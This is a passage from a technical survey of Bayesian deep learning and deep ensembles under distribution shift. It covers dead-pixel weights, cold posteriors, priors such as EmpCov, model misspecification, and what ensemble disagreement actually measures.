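| Deep ensemble | 88.5% | 77.0% | 79.3% |
| Mean-field inference | 86.5% | 75.4% | 75.5% |
| Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics | 89.3% | 78.8% | 78.0% |
| Stochastic-gradient HMC with a cyclical step size | 89.6% | 76.4% | 80.9% |

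HMC had the lowest average accuracy on corrupted images, although the difference between it and the single network was well within the variation between runs. The single network was more accurate than HMC at high corruption intensities. Compared with plain Langevin dynamics, the cyclical sampler matched HMC's predictions more often and was less accurate on corrupted images. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that good performance by approximate Bayesian methods on such images may be a sign of a poor approximation.

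HMC was still slightly better than the ensemble at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Its AUROC for distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from those in CIFAR-100, a similar data set with different classes, was 0.857, against 0.853 for the ensemble. When the unfamiliar inputs were photographs of house numbers (the SVHN data set), HMC scored 0.881 and the ensemble 0.853. A specialised detector scored 0.882 on CIFAR-100 and 0.991 on SVHN.

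It is uncertain how closely the samples matched the true posterior. About 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 passed a standard convergence test, but some individual weights clearly failed it. A chain chose the same class as the other two on 94% of clean images but only 86% of corrupted ones, so the samples are most doubtful on corrupted images, where the surprising result appeared. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues, 2022) argues that even state-of-the-art sampling with impractical amounts of computation does not represent the posterior faithfully. The later explanation of the result, however, is a theorem about the exact posterior, so it does not depend on the quality of the samples.

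### Weights the data never tested

In the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are black (value 0) in every image. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) uses these "dead pixels" to explain the poor results of Bayesian averaging.

When a feature is 0 in every training example, its product with its weight w is also 0, whatever w is. The network uses the feature only through this product, so the likelihood does not depend on w. If w has the prior N(0, 1), a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and this prior is independent of the priors for the other weights, then the posterior for w is also N(0, 1), however many training examples there are.

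Now suppose the feature equals 3 in a test input. The network adds 3w to its sum, which is noise with mean 0 and variance 9 across posterior samples. A hundred such features would add noise with variance 900.

Ordinary training with regularisation searches for the single most probable set of weights, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) solution. Since w doesn't affect the fit, only the penalty on large weights matters, and that is smallest at w = 0. The feature then has no effect on the fitted network's predictions, whatever value it takes.

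In a linear model, the noise has mean 0, so the averaged prediction equals the MAP prediction and only its variance grows. In a neural network, averaging does not fully cancel the noise. If the other inputs to a ReLU unit add up to 0, the unit's output is max(0, 3w), which averages about 1.2 instead of 0. Drawing more samples does not correct this error, because their average converges to about 1.2.

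The result also covers pixels that vary but do so together. Suppose two pixels always have the same value in training. The data then determine the sum of their weights, w₁ + w₂, but have no bearing on the difference, w₁ − w₂, which keeps its prior variance of 2. If the pixels take the values 3 and 1 in a test image, their contribution is

3w₁ + w₂ = 2(w₁ + w₂) + (w₁ − w₂)

and the second term is noise that the training data never constrained. The general proof covers any linear combination of features that is constant throughout training. It rotates the axes so that this combination becomes a single dead feature, and an independent Gaussian prior with equal variances looks the same after the rotation. For convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, what matters is whether such a combination exists within the small patches that the filters cover.

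Izmailov and colleagues tested this on MNIST. Along directions in which the training images barely vary, the sampled weights followed their prior distribution almost exactly, while the MAP weights were close to zero. Adding noise to test images along the 50 directions of lowest variance hurt the Bayesian average but barely affected the MAP network. The two were about equally robust to noise along the 50 directions of highest variance.

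The explanation also fits which kinds of image corruption reduced accuracy most. Noise changes an image in every direction, including those in which the training images are constant. Shifting a digit sideways leaves its patches mostly unchanged, and Bayesian neural networks remained accurate under such shifts. On the most heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 images, the HMC average for ResNet-20 was 44% accurate and the MAP network was 69% accurate, although HMC was over five points better on clean images.

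Very small training sets create the same problem, because many combinations of features happen to be constant in a small sample. With 50 MNIST digits for training, HMC reached 53% accuracy on ordinary test digits and MAP reached 66%. With 1,000 digits, both reached 90%. Raina and Schmah found the opposite ranking with 500 digits, so the effect of scarce data also depends on the network and how its posterior is approximated.

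Bayesian averaging sometimes does better than a single network under shift. In one experiment, researchers added ten pixels that gave away the digit's class to the training images, then removed them at test time. A convolutional Bayesian network was then 64% accurate, compared with 49% for a single MAP network and 73% for an ensemble of ten. The added pixels varied across the training images, so the weights attached to them did not stay at the prior.

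### Why cruder methods held up better

The members of a deep ensemble are approximately MAP solutions, so each has near-zero weights in the untested directions, and so does their average. This holds only if training uses regularisation or starts from small weights. Otherwise, the weights in those directions keep their large random initial values, and the networks become fragile too.

Mean-field inference benefits from the same independence between weights that made it overconfident between clusters of data. With independent weights, w₁ + w₂ and w₁ − w₂ always have the same variance. When the data make the sum precise, the approximation must also make the difference precise, even though the data don't constrain it. On MNIST digits with Gaussian noise, mean-field inference reached 63% accuracy, compared with 43% for HMC and 71% for MAP. On brightened digits it reached 69%, compared with 22%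 for HMC and 51% for MAP. Mean-field inference has no such protection when a single pixel is dead, because an independent Gaussian can exactly match the prior for the weight on that pixel.

*Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (Loaiza-Ganem, 2025) shows that a deep ensemble performs exact Bayesian averaging under a prior learned from the data, which places all its weight on a few isolated points. On this reading, HMC's poor result on corrupted images is evidence against the usual Gaussian prior, not against averaging itself.

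Whether the wide posterior is a mistake depends on the shift, and cannot be determined from the training data. Suppose a machine's warning light was off throughout training and then comes on. The Bayesian average treats the light's effect as unknown, while the MAP network treats it as zero. If the light signals a fault, uncertainty is the better response. If the new feature is a speck in the corner of a photograph, ignoring it is better. Izmailov and colleagues object that a good method should not become so uncertain about an image that is still clearly recognisable.

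### Cold posteriors

Researchers had already been altering the posterior to get better predictions. The usual change raises it to a power set by a temperature T:

p_T(w|D) ∝ (p(D|w) p(w))^(1/T)

At T = 1 this is the ordinary posterior. Below 1 it is a cold posterior, which is sharper and puts more weight on the best-fitting networks. In 2020 Wenzel and colleagues reported that Bayesian networks at T = 1 did worse than a single ordinary network and needed a cold posterior to do well, which would count against Bayes' rule.

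Izmailov and colleagues traced most of this effect to data augmentation, which adds randomly altered copies of the training images. When they ran Wenzel and colleagues' code with augmentation, lowering the temperature from T = 1 to T = 0.1 raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 87.5% to 91.1%. Without augmentation, the same change reduced accuracy from 86.9% to 85.2%. This may be because the altered copies act as extra data, which the ordinary formula does not count but a lower temperature partly accounts for.

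Cooling has a separate effect under shift because it sharpens the prior along with the likelihood. A dead feature's weight then has the posterior N(0, T) instead of N(0, 1), so at T = 0.01 the test value of 3 adds noise of variance 0.09 instead of 9. In the first study, cooling a small network to T = 0.001 closed the gap between HMC and ordinary training on noisy digits. In the second, Izmailov and colleagues tried T = 0.01 on a wider range of damage and found gains on some kinds of noise, losses on brightened and striped digits, and no significant improvement on average. A single temperature sharpens the posterior in every direction, including those in which the data justify a wide one.

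### Repairing the prior

A more selective remedy narrows the prior only where the inputs barely vary. Izmailov and colleagues proposed the EmpCov prior, which gives the first layer's weights the distribution

N(0, αΣ + εI)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, α sets the overall scale, I is the identity matrix and ε is a small constant. For a dead feature, Σ contributes nothing and the prior variance is just ε. With ε = 0.0001, the test value of 3 adds noise of variance 0.0009. The prior uses the training inputs but not their labels.

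EmpCov made the Bayesian average perform about as well as deep ensembles in most tests. For a convolutional network on MNIST, it raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 33% to 58%. It did little for brightened or foggy digits, because these corruptions also raise the average pixel value. If every pixel rises by c, a filter's output changes by c times the sum of its weights, even if the unneeded weights are small. A second prior, SumFilter, pulls that sum towards zero. It helped greatly with brightness and fog but not with Gaussian noise.

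So each prior protects against the damage its designers had in mind. EmpCov can also fail because it favours the directions in which the inputs vary most. If the training digits appeared on many kinds of patterned wallpaper, the pattern might vary more than the digits, and the prior would restrict the useful weights more than the useless ones. Wang and Aitchison point out that the older Zellner g-prior does the reverse, enlarging weights in directions where the inputs vary little. They expect it to suit data whose informative features have very different scales.

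Wang and Aitchison (2022), in *Robustness to corruption in pre-trained Bayesian neural networks*, corrected the test inputs without changing the posterior. Their method, ShiftMatch, adjusts the values at each layer for a batch of corrupted test images so that their means and spatial covariances match those from training. If the dead feature equals 3 throughout the batch, ShiftMatch moves it back to 0, so its random weight doesn't harm the prediction. ShiftMatch needs no retraining, so they could apply it to the 2021 HMC samples. At the highest level of corruption, it improved the Bayesian average by 24.6% and ensembles by 12.4%.

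The corrected HMC average convincingly beat plain deep ensembles, which EmpCov had only matched. But ShiftMatch needs a batch of corrupted images from the deployment source, which the plain ensembles didn't have. Because it needs a batch, it can't help with the first strange input to arrive. Matching means and covariances would also erase a change that mattered, such as the warning light coming on across a whole batch.

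Sharma and colleagues tested whether every weight needs a distribution. They compared fully random networks with ones that fix most weights at fitted values, using four kinds of inference and eight data sets, and found no systematic benefit from making all the weights random. If fixed weights predict as well, there is less reason to let the prior determine first-layer weights that the training data don't constrain.

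Combining ensembles with Bayesian posteriors has also produced mixed results. Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, found that ensembles of Bayesian networks scored better than ordinary ensembles on out-of-distribution measures, but that large ensembles of Bayesian networks did worse than ordinary ones on familiar data. *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (2026) still treats whether approximate averaging systematically improves reliability under shift as an open question.

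### Narrowing onto the closest wrong model

In the dead-pixel case, the model class contains a good solution, since the MAP network does well, but the posterior does not contract towards it. Izmailov and colleagues distinguish this from an older problem, in which the class contains no good solution and the posterior contracts anyway.

Suppose a coin is fair, but the only two models under consideration give heads a probability of 0.2 and 0.7. Predicting with the true probabilities gives a log loss of 1 bit per toss. The average loss is 1.13 bits for the 0.7 model and 1.32 bits for the 0.2 model. Each model's excess loss over the true probabilities, 0.13 and 0.32 bits respectively, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the truth to that model.

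Under Bayes' rule, each toss changes the odds between the two models by a factor that depends, on average, on the gap between their losses. If the models start with equal weights, the odds after 50 heads in 100 tosses are about 800,000 to 1 in favour of the 0.7 model. The averaged forecast is then 0.70 and will stay near there however long the tossing continues. A fixed mixture with 40% of the weight on the 0.2 model would have forecast exactly 0.5.

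Bayesian model averaging assumes that one of the models is true, and the posterior weights represent uncertainty about which one. As data accumulate, that uncertainty goes away and the average reduces to a single model. Thomas Minka made this point in a 2000 note, *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*.

For models that predict an output from an input, the divergence is averaged over the training inputs. Under standard conditions, the posterior concentrates on the model with the lowest average divergence. That model can be accurate where training data are common but wrong where there are none, because errors there don't affect the average.

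### A straight line through a curve

Let the true relation be y = x², plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and let the training inputs be spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1. The analyst assumes a straight line with noise of that size. Under Gaussian noise, the line closest in KL divergence is the one with the smallest average squared error. Its slope is the covariance of x and x² divided by the variance of x. Both are 1/12, so the slope is 1. The line must also pass through the mean of the data, where x is 1/2 and y is 1/3, so the intercept is −1/6. The posterior therefore converges to

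y = x − 1/6

Within the training range, this line is never off by more than 1/6. At x = 3 it gives 2.83, but the true value is 9.

With 100 training points and a nearly flat prior, the posterior standard deviation of the line's height at x = 3 is 0.087. With 10,000 points it is 0.0087, and in the limit it is zero. The error stays at 6.17. Even with the noise included, the true value is about 60 standard deviations from the forecast. An epistemic uncertainty score computed from this posterior would be close to zero at x = 3 despite the large error.

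The closest line depends on where the inputs lie. If they had been spread over the interval from 2 to 4, the posterior would have converged to 6x − 8.67, which gives 9.33 at x = 3 and is badly wrong near 0. If the class had contained the true curve, the posterior would have converged to that curve given enough data from either interval. So when the class is misspecified, covariate shift can change which model is best, even with unlimited data.

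A classical response, proposed by Hidetoshi Shimodaira in 2000, weights each training point by the ratio of its input's frequency in deployment to its frequency in training. This focuses the fit on inputs that are common in deployment, provided that the training set contains some of them. If all the training inputs lie between 0 and 1, for example, reweighting them provides no data about an input of 3.

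### M-closed and M-open problems

José Bernardo and Adrian Smith distinguished these situations in their textbook *Bayesian Theory* (1994). A problem is M-closed if one of the candidate models is true, even though nobody knows which. It is M-open if none of them is true and the analyst has no full description of the data-generating process. They also described an M-completed case, in which the analyst has such a description but finds it too unwieldy to use.

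In an M-closed problem, a posterior weight of 0.9 can mean a 90% probability that the model is true. In an M-open problem, no candidate is true, so the weight reflects how well the model predicted the training data compared with the other candidates. The average can still be useful, but its spread measures uncertainty about which candidate is closest to the truth under the training input distribution, and leaves out how far that candidate is from the truth.

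Most deployed systems face M-open problems, though the misspecification may be slight on familiar data. A flexible network could fit the curve almost perfectly between x = 0 and x = 1, but its forecast at x = 3 would depend mostly on its prior over functions.

### Giving the data less weight

When the class contains many models, the posterior can favour models that are worse than the closest one. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models, and a Proposal for Repairing It*, Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen (2017) studied regression with a class of models that contained the correct average relation but assumed the same noise everywhere. In their simulated data, about half of the points had no noise. As the sample grew, the posterior moved towards worse models with more and more unnecessary terms.

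Their explanation is that Bayes' rule gives weight to a collection of models if their average predicts well, even if the individual models don't. When the noise assumption is wrong, an average of several poor models can predict better than the best one alone, because the average can take a shape that no single model has. The posterior then concentrates on models that are individually far from the truth. The averaged prediction has low log loss on the data, but a regression line drawn from the posterior predicts badly.

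Their remedy is a generalised posterior, which raises only the likelihood to a power η:

p_η(w|D) ∝ p(D|w)^η p(w)

With η = 0.5, a hundred observations count as fifty, so the prior's extra weight on simple models lasts longer. Their SafeBayes procedure chooses η by going through the observations in order and picking the value at which individual models drawn from the posterior, rather than their average, would have predicted best. In their simulations, this largely removed the problem.

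This change is the opposite of a cold posterior, which raises the likelihood to a power above 1. Cooling suppresses weights that the data constrain only loosely, whereas a small η slows the posterior's concentration on the wrong models.

A small η increases the straight-line model's uncertainty by far too little to cover its error. With 10,000 points and η = 0.1, the standard deviation at x = 3 rises from 0.0087 to 0.028, but the best line is still x − 1/6 and its error there is over 6. Generalised posteriors can restore convergence to the closest model in the class, but this doesn't help when the closest model under the training inputs is useless in deployment.

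### Checking and expanding the model

Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi (2013) gave a different Bayesian reply in *Philosophy and the Practice of Bayesian Statistics*. On their view, a posterior is always conditional on a model that the analyst expects to be false in some respect. After fitting the model, the analyst should therefore simulate data from it, compare them with the real data, and expand the model where the two differ. Bayes' rule covers the fitting but not the decision that the whole model class is inadequate.

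The straight line fails such a check. With 10,000 points, the real outcomes in the middle fifth of the range are on average 0.08 below the line. In data simulated from the line, that average would almost never differ from the line by more than 0.01. The real outcomes fall below the line in the middle and above it at both ends, which suggests adding a squared term.

The next table shows the results at x = 3 when the analyst adds that term and then extends the model further, again with 10,000 points and a nearly flat prior. The second column is the value the forecast converges to as data accumulate.

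| Model | Forecast at x = 3 | Posterior standard deviation with 10,000 points |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2.83 | 0.009 |
| Up to x² | 9 | 0.08 |
| Up to x³ | 9 | 0.8 |
| Up to x⁴ | 9 | 8 |

Adding the squared term removes the error. Each further term multiplies the uncertainty by about ten, because points between 0 and 1 provide little information about the effect of a cubic or quartic term at 3. A model class that is too small therefore gives false confidence, but enlarging it makes the forecast depend more on the prior, as with the dead pixels.

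The last three models fit the training range equally well and would all pass the check. Bayesian averaging over them would usually favour the one with the fewest terms. That is the right choice only if the curve continues as x² after x = 1 rather than bending away, and the 10,000 points are equally likely in both cases.

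## Deep ensembles and what their disagreement measures

A deep ensemble gives the analyst several candidate models without requiring a choice of prior. Averaging the predictions of its separately trained networks usually improves accuracy, and after a 2019 benchmark by Ovadia and colleagues, deep ensembles became the leading baseline under distribution shift. Many users also treat disagreement among the members as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. That use is harder to defend, because members can make the same mistake and because their disagreement depends on the size of the networks as well as on the data.

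### The 2016 algorithm

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, wanted an alternative to Bayesian networks that needed few changes to ordinary training. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a proper scoring rule, such as log loss, as the training loss. A regression network outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for each input, and its loss is ½ log σ² + (y − μ)²/2σ², plus a constant.
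2. Give each of M networks its own random starting weights. The recommended M is 5.
3. Train every network separately on the whole training set, with the examples in a different random order each time.
4. Optionally, pair each training input with an altered copy and train on both. The copy moves every feature by about 1% of its range, in whichever direction raises the loss. This pushes the network towards similar predictions for nearby inputs.
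5. Average the M predicted distributions with equal weights.

In regression, the variance of the averaged distribution is the average of the networks' own variances plus the variance of their means. If three networks predict 2, 4 and 6, each with a variance of 1, the ensemble's mean is 4 and its variance is 1 + 2.67 = 3.67.

An older, simpler method trains the networks on squared error, so that each outputs only a mean, and uses the spread of the means as the total uncertainty. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested this on 20 noisy points from a cubic curve and found that it worked less well than training the networks to predict a variance too. The spread doesn't measure noise in the outcomes, because networks that have all learned the right curve predict the same means however noisy the outcomes are.

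Random forests and other older ensembles make their members differ by giving each one a different sample of the data. The usual method, bagging, draws N examples with replacement from a set of N, so each sample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Bagging made the results worse in the 2016 experiments. The random starting weights already made the networks differ, and a network that sees fewer distinct examples tends to be less accurate.

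### How random starts lead to different functions

Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and each input always equals the outcome in training. Any two weights that add up to 1 then fit perfectly. Because the inputs are equal, each training step changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them never changes.

A run that starts at (0.3, −0.1) therefore ends at (0.7, 0.3), and one that starts at (−0.2, 0.4) ends at (0.2, 0.8). They agree on every training example, but for the input (3, 1) the first predicts 2.4 and the second 1.4. If the starting weights are a tenth as large, the predictions are 2.04 and 1.94, so the disagreement shrinks by a factor of ten even though the data and the fit are the same. A small penalty on large weights removes nearly all of it, because both runs then end near (0.5, 0.5). In directions that the data don't constrain, disagreement depends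 on the starting weights and the penalty, much as a Bayesian posterior there depends on the prior.

Deep networks have a further source of variety, because training can end in many separate solutions. Solutions with different weights can still be the same function, since reordering a network's hidden units changes its list of weights but none of its predictions. Stanislav Fort, Huiyi Hu and Balaji Lakshminarayanan therefore compared predictions as well as weights in *Deep Ensembles: A Loss Landscape Perspective* (2019). Networks trained from different starting weights had similar accuracy but made different mistakes, while snapshots from late in a single run made mostly the same ones. Sampling weights around one solution, as dropout and Gaussian approximations do, also gave less varied predictions than retraining from new starting weights.

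### Approximate Bayes or a combination of models

Andrew Wilson and Pavel Izmailov argued in 2020 that this variety makes deep ensembles a good approximation to Bayesian model averaging. Samples from a Gaussian around one solution are nearly the same function. Five separately trained networks may come from five different regions of high posterior probability, and so contribute more to an estimate of the integral over weights. The Hamiltonian Monte Carlo comparison gives this some support, since the ensemble matched the reference posterior's predictions on corrupted images more often than mean-field inference did.

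Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had instead interpreted their method as a combination of models. Minka (2002), in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, a later version of his 2000 note, describes Bayesian averaging as "soft model selection" because its weights express doubt about which single model is true. A combination, by contrast, can work by making predictions that no single member could make, as the fixed mixture of two wrong models did for the fair coin. A deep ensemble's weights stay at 1/M however much data arrives, so it does not end up relying only on its best member.

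Averaging with equal weights helps only if the average can take a shape that no single member can. The average of several straight lines is another straight line. If every member fits a line to the earlier curve, they all fit the same line, and the ensemble is as wrong and as confident outside the training range as the Bayesian posterior was. Networks gain more from averaging because the average of five regression networks is a network five times as wide, with no connections between its five parts, and it can take shapes that a single member cannot.

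Posterior probability doesn't justify the equal weights either. Training finds solutions according to how easily the optimiser reaches them from a random start, which may not match their posterior weight. Loaiza-Ganem shows that an ensemble is an exact Bayesian average under a prior learned from the data, which makes the two interpretations formally compatible. But that prior gives no weight to functions outside the ensemble, so the average excludes any that fit the data equally well but that training missed.

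If an ensemble approximates the posterior with a few points, spreading each point into a small distribution should bring it closer to the real posterior and improve its predictions. Jordahn and colleagues tested this by training each network 30 times on data sets of images, film reviews and molecules, and forming ensembles of 2, 5, 10 and 20 members. They added local uncertainty around each member by three methods, including a last-layer Laplace approximation and SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights that training passes through.

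The added uncertainty helped single networks. Among five methods ranked by log score, where 1 is best, SWAG had an average rank of 1.4 and ordinary networks 4.6. With 20 members, ordinary ensembles did better than SWAG, with an average rank of 2.2 against 3.1. Drawing more samples did not close the gap. On two image data sets, narrowing the Gaussians almost always improved the score, and weights learned from validation examples were almost exactly equal.

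Large Bayesian ensembles had only a very small advantage at detecting unfamiliar inputs. The experiment is stronger evidence against these particular approximations than against Bayesian averaging, since two of the three methods used Gaussians and two covered only the last layer. Jordahn and colleagues also tuned each member separately, and averaging well-calibrated members can produce an underconfident ensemble.

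### Errors that the members share

Averaging removes only the part of the error that differs between members. Suppose each of M members has an error with mean 0 and variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ. The average of the errors then has variance

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/M

Adding members to the ensemble shrinks only the second term. With σ² = 1, ρ = 0.8 and M = 10, the expected squared error of the ensemble is 0.8 + 0.02 = 0.82. A hundred members would lower it only to 0.802.

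An analyst who doesn't know the true outcome can see only how far the members' predictions are from each other. The expected sample variance of those predictions, with the usual divisor of M − 1, is (1 − ρ)σ², or 0.2 in this example. The shared part of the error doesn't affect this spread because it moves all the members together.

| Correlation between errors | Ensemble's squared error (M = 10) | Variance among members | Error divided by variance |
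|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 4.1 |
| 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.05 | 19.1 |

As the correlation between the models' errors rises, the ensemble's error grows while the disagreement falls. An analyst could measure the ratio of error to disagreement on held-out data and multiply the disagreement by it, but this works only until the correlation changes. If the ratio is 4.1 on familiar inputs and the correlation rises to 0.95 in deployment, the corrected figure is still too small by a factor of nearly five.

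The members of a deep ensemble are likely to share errors because they have the same architecture and training procedure and are trained on the same examples, with the same wrong labels and gaps. The bank's loan models are an extreme case, in which every member underestimates the default rate in the same way after interest rates rise.

The variance among the members' predictions, computed with divisor M, exactly equals the members' average squared error minus the squared error of their average prediction. Disagreement therefore measures how much averaging reduces expected squared error compared with picking a member at random, whether the average is close to the truth or far from it. For example, suppose two models give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 to an event that happens. Their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13. The averaged forecast of 0.7 has a squared error of 0.09,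 and the difference of 0.04 is the variance of the two forecasts.

### A larger network can match the ensemble

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, tested whether disagreement contributes anything that a single network could not. They trained ten ensembles of five networks on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, then compared how each ensemble behaved on ordinary test images and on shifted ones, which included newly collected test sets, pictures from another source and digitally corrupted images.

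Abe and colleagues split the ensemble's total uncertainty into the variance among members and the members' average uncertainty. Each member's uncertainty was 1 minus the sum of its squared class probabilities, which is 0 for a certain prediction and 0.5 for an even split between two classes. Members disagreed more on shifted images, as earlier work had found, but the individual networks were also less certain on them. When the researchers compared familiar and shifted images on which the individual networks were equally uncertain, the disagreement was almost the same. The gap was a few percentage points at most or was not statistically significant.

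If disagreement tracked a lack of evidence separately from noise, it should have been higher on the shifted images even in this matched comparison. Abe and colleagues showed that exact Bayesian inference behaves that way in a case where they could compute it, and they advise against treating ensemble members as true posterior samples. Disagreement can still help flag shifted images because it rises on them, but on these data sets it mostly repeated information already in the networks' own probabilities.

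A second experiment compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one wider network. Both had a Brier score of 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set. For each image, the researchers measured how much the ensemble and the wide network each improved on a single ResNet-18. The two improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1, about as high as one would expect from two ensembles with matched performance. The ensemble's disagreement on an image therefore gave a fair estimate of how much a bigger network would help with that image.

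They also looked for effective robustness, meaning better performance under shift than a model's score on familiar data would predict. Across 137 CIFAR-10 models and 78 ImageNet models, accuracy on familiar images largely determined accuracy on shifted ones. Ensembles followed the same trend as single networks, and the coefficients of their trend lines differed by at most 1%. The same was true for log loss, Brier score and a squared measure of calibration error. Mixing different architectures in one ensemble did not help either.

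All these tests used image classifiers large enough to fit their training data almost perfectly. Abe and colleagues expect their results to depend on that and do not extend them to random forests. Their shifted images belonged to the same classes as the training images, so the experiments did not cover how ensemble members behave on new classes. A single network that matches an ensemble is not always easy to train, and an ensemble remains a dependable way to improve a network that already works.

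### Random features and the effect of capacity

Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2025), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, proved a version of this result for random-feature models, which are simpler. A random-feature model passes its input through D randomly chosen functions and learns only how to weight their outputs. It resembles a wide network in which training changes only the last layer. The model is overparameterised when D exceeds N, the number of training points. Many weightings then fit the data exactly, and gradient descent starting from zero converges to the one with the smallest weights.

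Each ensemble member draws its own random functions and fits the same data. Dern and colleagues proved that the average of infinitely many such members is exactly the prediction of a single model with infinitely many features. Members therefore vary around that infinite model, and

variance among members = expected (member's prediction − infinite model's prediction)²

The right-hand side measures how far a prediction would typically move if the model became much larger. It doesn't include the infinite model's own error, so disagreement is small at any input where the finite members happen to lie close to the infinite model, even if that model is badly wrong there.

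The result requires more features than data points and no ridge penalty (a penalty on the squared weights). With a small penalty it holds approximately, and the gap grows at most in proportion to the penalty. The random features must not take extreme values too often, and enough of them must be independent for an exact fit. ReLU features can violate that last condition, but smooth functions that approximate ReLU arbitrarily closely do meet it.

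There is one case in which the Bayesian reading survives. If the random features are Gaussian, the variance at a new input x\* is

(Gaussian process posterior variance at x\*) × C / (D − N − 1)

where C is the same for every input. Disagreement then ranks inputs exactly as a Gaussian process would. Its size still means something different. With six training points, raising D from 200 to 2,000 cuts the disagreement roughly tenfold although no evidence has been added. C also depends on the outcomes, so doubling every outcome quadruples the disagreement, whereas the variance of a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel would stay the same.

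ReLU features are not Gaussian, and with six training points and 200 features the ensemble's variance differed substantially from the Gaussian process's. Dern and colleagues also trained real networks on 12,000 California house-price records. Ensembles had almost the same error as larger single networks with the same total number of parameters, though the change as models became overparameterised was less sharp than in the random-feature models. The theorem also doesn't account for the way ordinary networks learn their features during training.

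### Disagreement shrinks as models grow

In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024), Kirsch first makes models larger explicitly, by treating a whole ensemble as a single model, and examines how much several such ensembles disagree. If predictions from separate networks have a variance of 0.04 at some input, averages over groups of 12 have a variance of 0.0033. As the groups grow, their averages approach the same value and the mutual information between them falls to zero. The networks inside each group still disagree as much as before, but comparing the groups' averages no longer reveals this.

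He divided 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups of increasing size, from 24 groups of one to two groups of 12. As the groups grew, mutual information on pictures of house numbers fell, and the AUROC for detecting those pictures slowly declined.

Kirsch suggests that something similar happens inside a single wide network, whose layers average over many units. In ensembles of ten small fully connected networks trained on MNIST digits, widening the hidden layers reduced mutual information on both digits and clothing, while accuracy stayed about the same. The AUROC for telling digits from clothing improved slightly. Disagreement can therefore shrink on all inputs and still rank them well, but an alarm threshold fixed before the change would no longer work. Kirsch also cites Fellaji and Pennerath, who found that detection got significantly worse with width for similar networks trained on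 CIFAR-10.

Kirsch looked for hidden variety in one very wide MNIST network by searching for ten different subsets of weights that each classified the digits well. Together they recovered almost as much mutual information as ten separately trained networks of the same width. But their predictive entropy was worse at detecting clothing images than that of the original single network. Kirsch says that these experiments are consistent with averaging inside wide networks but do not establish it as the cause. The result is proven for explicit groups of networks, but its extension to width is a hypothesis.

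Together with the random-feature theorem, this makes it hard to compare raw disagreement across model sizes. An ensemble of larger networks may disagree less because its members predict better, or only because they are closer to a common function that is wrong in deployment.

### Equal validation scores, different deployment behaviour

Even a perfect description of how models vary across random starts would cover only some of the models that the data allow. This problem is usually called underspecification, a name given by Alexander D'Amour and colleagues (2020) in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that score equally well on held-out data from the training source but behave differently on data from other sources.

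One of their illustrations is a standard epidemic model. Infected people pass on a disease at rate β and recover at rate γ, so early in an outbreak the number of cases grows at rate β − γ. Suppose the early data show growth of 0.2 per day. Both β = 0.3 with γ = 0.1 and β = 0.6 with γ = 0.4 fit, and held-out data from the same weeks cannot separate them. But if nobody intervenes, 30% of the population is infected at the peak under the first pair, and 6% under the second.

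D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. In one test they trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. The classifiers had nearly identical accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but their accuracy varied much more on some kinds of corrupted photographs. Choosing the one with the best validation score would therefore have been close to choosing at random for accuracy on those corrupted photographs.

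An ensemble of those classifiers can expose some of this ambiguity, because its members give different answers on the corrupted images. In the epidemic example, an ensemble would do so only if different random starts led to different pairs of rates. A procedure that always began with the same guess for γ might return nearly the same pair each time. Neural networks are also biased towards particular solutions. In 2020 Harshay Shah and colleagues reported that networks tend to rely on the simplest predictive feature, even when a more complex one predicts the outcome just as well. If every camel in the training set stands on sand and every cow on grass, all the members may learn to recognise the ground. They would then all classify a cow on a beach as a camel.

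### Training for useful disagreement

Increasing diversity indiscriminately can make an ensemble worse. Dern and colleagues list several studies in which bagging and similar techniques harmed deep ensembles. Accurate models have to agree on most familiar inputs, so diversity is useful only where the training data don't determine the answer.

Randomised priors are meant to preserve variety in those places. In the version that Ian Osband, John Aslanides and Albin Cassirer proposed in 2018, each member is the sum of a fixed random network and a trainable one. Training fits the sum to the data, but the fixed networks still differ away from the data. For linear regression with Gaussian noise, a variant of this recipe gives exact samples from the posterior. In the earlier regression through the origin, the squared inputs summed to 99 and the posterior variance of the slope was 0.01. Each member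 draws its own prior slope from N(0, 1), adds fresh noise of variance 1 to the outcomes, and fits a slope with a penalty for departing from its own draw. The fitted slopes then have variance (99 + 1)/100² = 0.01. Ordinary members, all penalised for departing from 0, would find the same slope.

The disagreement is then only as informative as the random functions that the analyst adds. If those functions respond to pixels that were black throughout training, the ensemble members will also respond to them arbitrarily. The same problem worsened the predictions of exact Bayesian averages on noisy digits.

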